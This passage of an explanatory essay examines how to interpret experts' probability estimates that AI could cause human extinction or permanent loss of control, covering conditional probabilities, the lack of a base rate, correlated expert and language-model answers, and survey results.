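Other sceptics expect the danger to be small. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports the optimists' argument that people dealt with nuclear power, population growth and the Y2K computer bug before any of them led to disaster. These examples show that people can adapt, but they are less impressive as a record of failed predictions, since nobody would survive to report a prediction of extinction that came true. The optimists' stronger argument is that even a very powerful AI would need people to build and run things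 in the physical world. This is close to RAND's point about maintainers and has the same limits.

### How 5 percent and 20 percent can agree

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20 percent chance that humanity permanently loses control to AI this century, and a 25 percent chance that everyone dies if it does. She thinks AI could cause extinction only in this way. Her probability of extinction is then

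0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 5 percent.

An expert might answer 20 percent when AI Impacts asks about extinction or permanent disempowerment, and 5 percent when a journalist asks whether AI will kill everyone. A reader who sees the two figures in different newspapers might think they came from two experts who disagree.

Researchers can also agree about extinction but disagree about loss of control. A colleague who sees a 50 percent chance of permanent loss of control, and a 10 percent chance of extinction if that happens, puts extinction at 5 percent, the same as the first researcher. A survey that asked only about extinction would miss their disagreement, and the combined question alone wouldn't show how much of the risk is extinction.

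### Probabilities without a base rate

People cannot check extinction forecasts the way they check weather forecasts, by counting how many of the days with a 10 percent forecast of rain were wet. Suppose one expert gives extinction a 10 percent chance within a decade, another gives it 1 percent, and you trust them equally. If humanity survives the decade, your trust in the first expert should fall only from 50 percent to 48. A forecast of 70 percent within three years is easier to test. If you began by trusting it and a 1 percent forecast equally, three years without extinction would reduce your trust in it to 23 percent, provided that its conditions held.

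Agreement between experts also doesn't help much unless they reached their views independently. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got a median of 10 percent, with the middle 90 percent of models between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models' answers varied far less than the researchers' had, and 88 percent of them listed loss of control as the most likely main cause. But language models are trained on much the same texts, including the published surveys, so these shouldn't be counted as 241 separate opinions. In 18 percent of cases, the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Human experts also read the surveys and each other's posts, so when several of them say "10 percent", they may partly be repeating one another.

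The figures are better evidence about opinions. About half of the researchers who answered in December 2024 gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance, which refutes the claim that only a fringe takes the danger seriously. The figures don't show that it is most researchers' main concern, and Portfolio mentions a study of over 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as theirs when they could write in any answer.

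Conditional estimates are more useful than a single number. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought a catastrophe causing mass death by 2100 would be five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. A reader who distrusts both percentages can still assess the reason given by both optimists and pessimists on the panel, that faster progress would leave too little time to adapt. Carlsmith's calculation is no better tested than Hinton's guess, but critics can see which premise to dispute.
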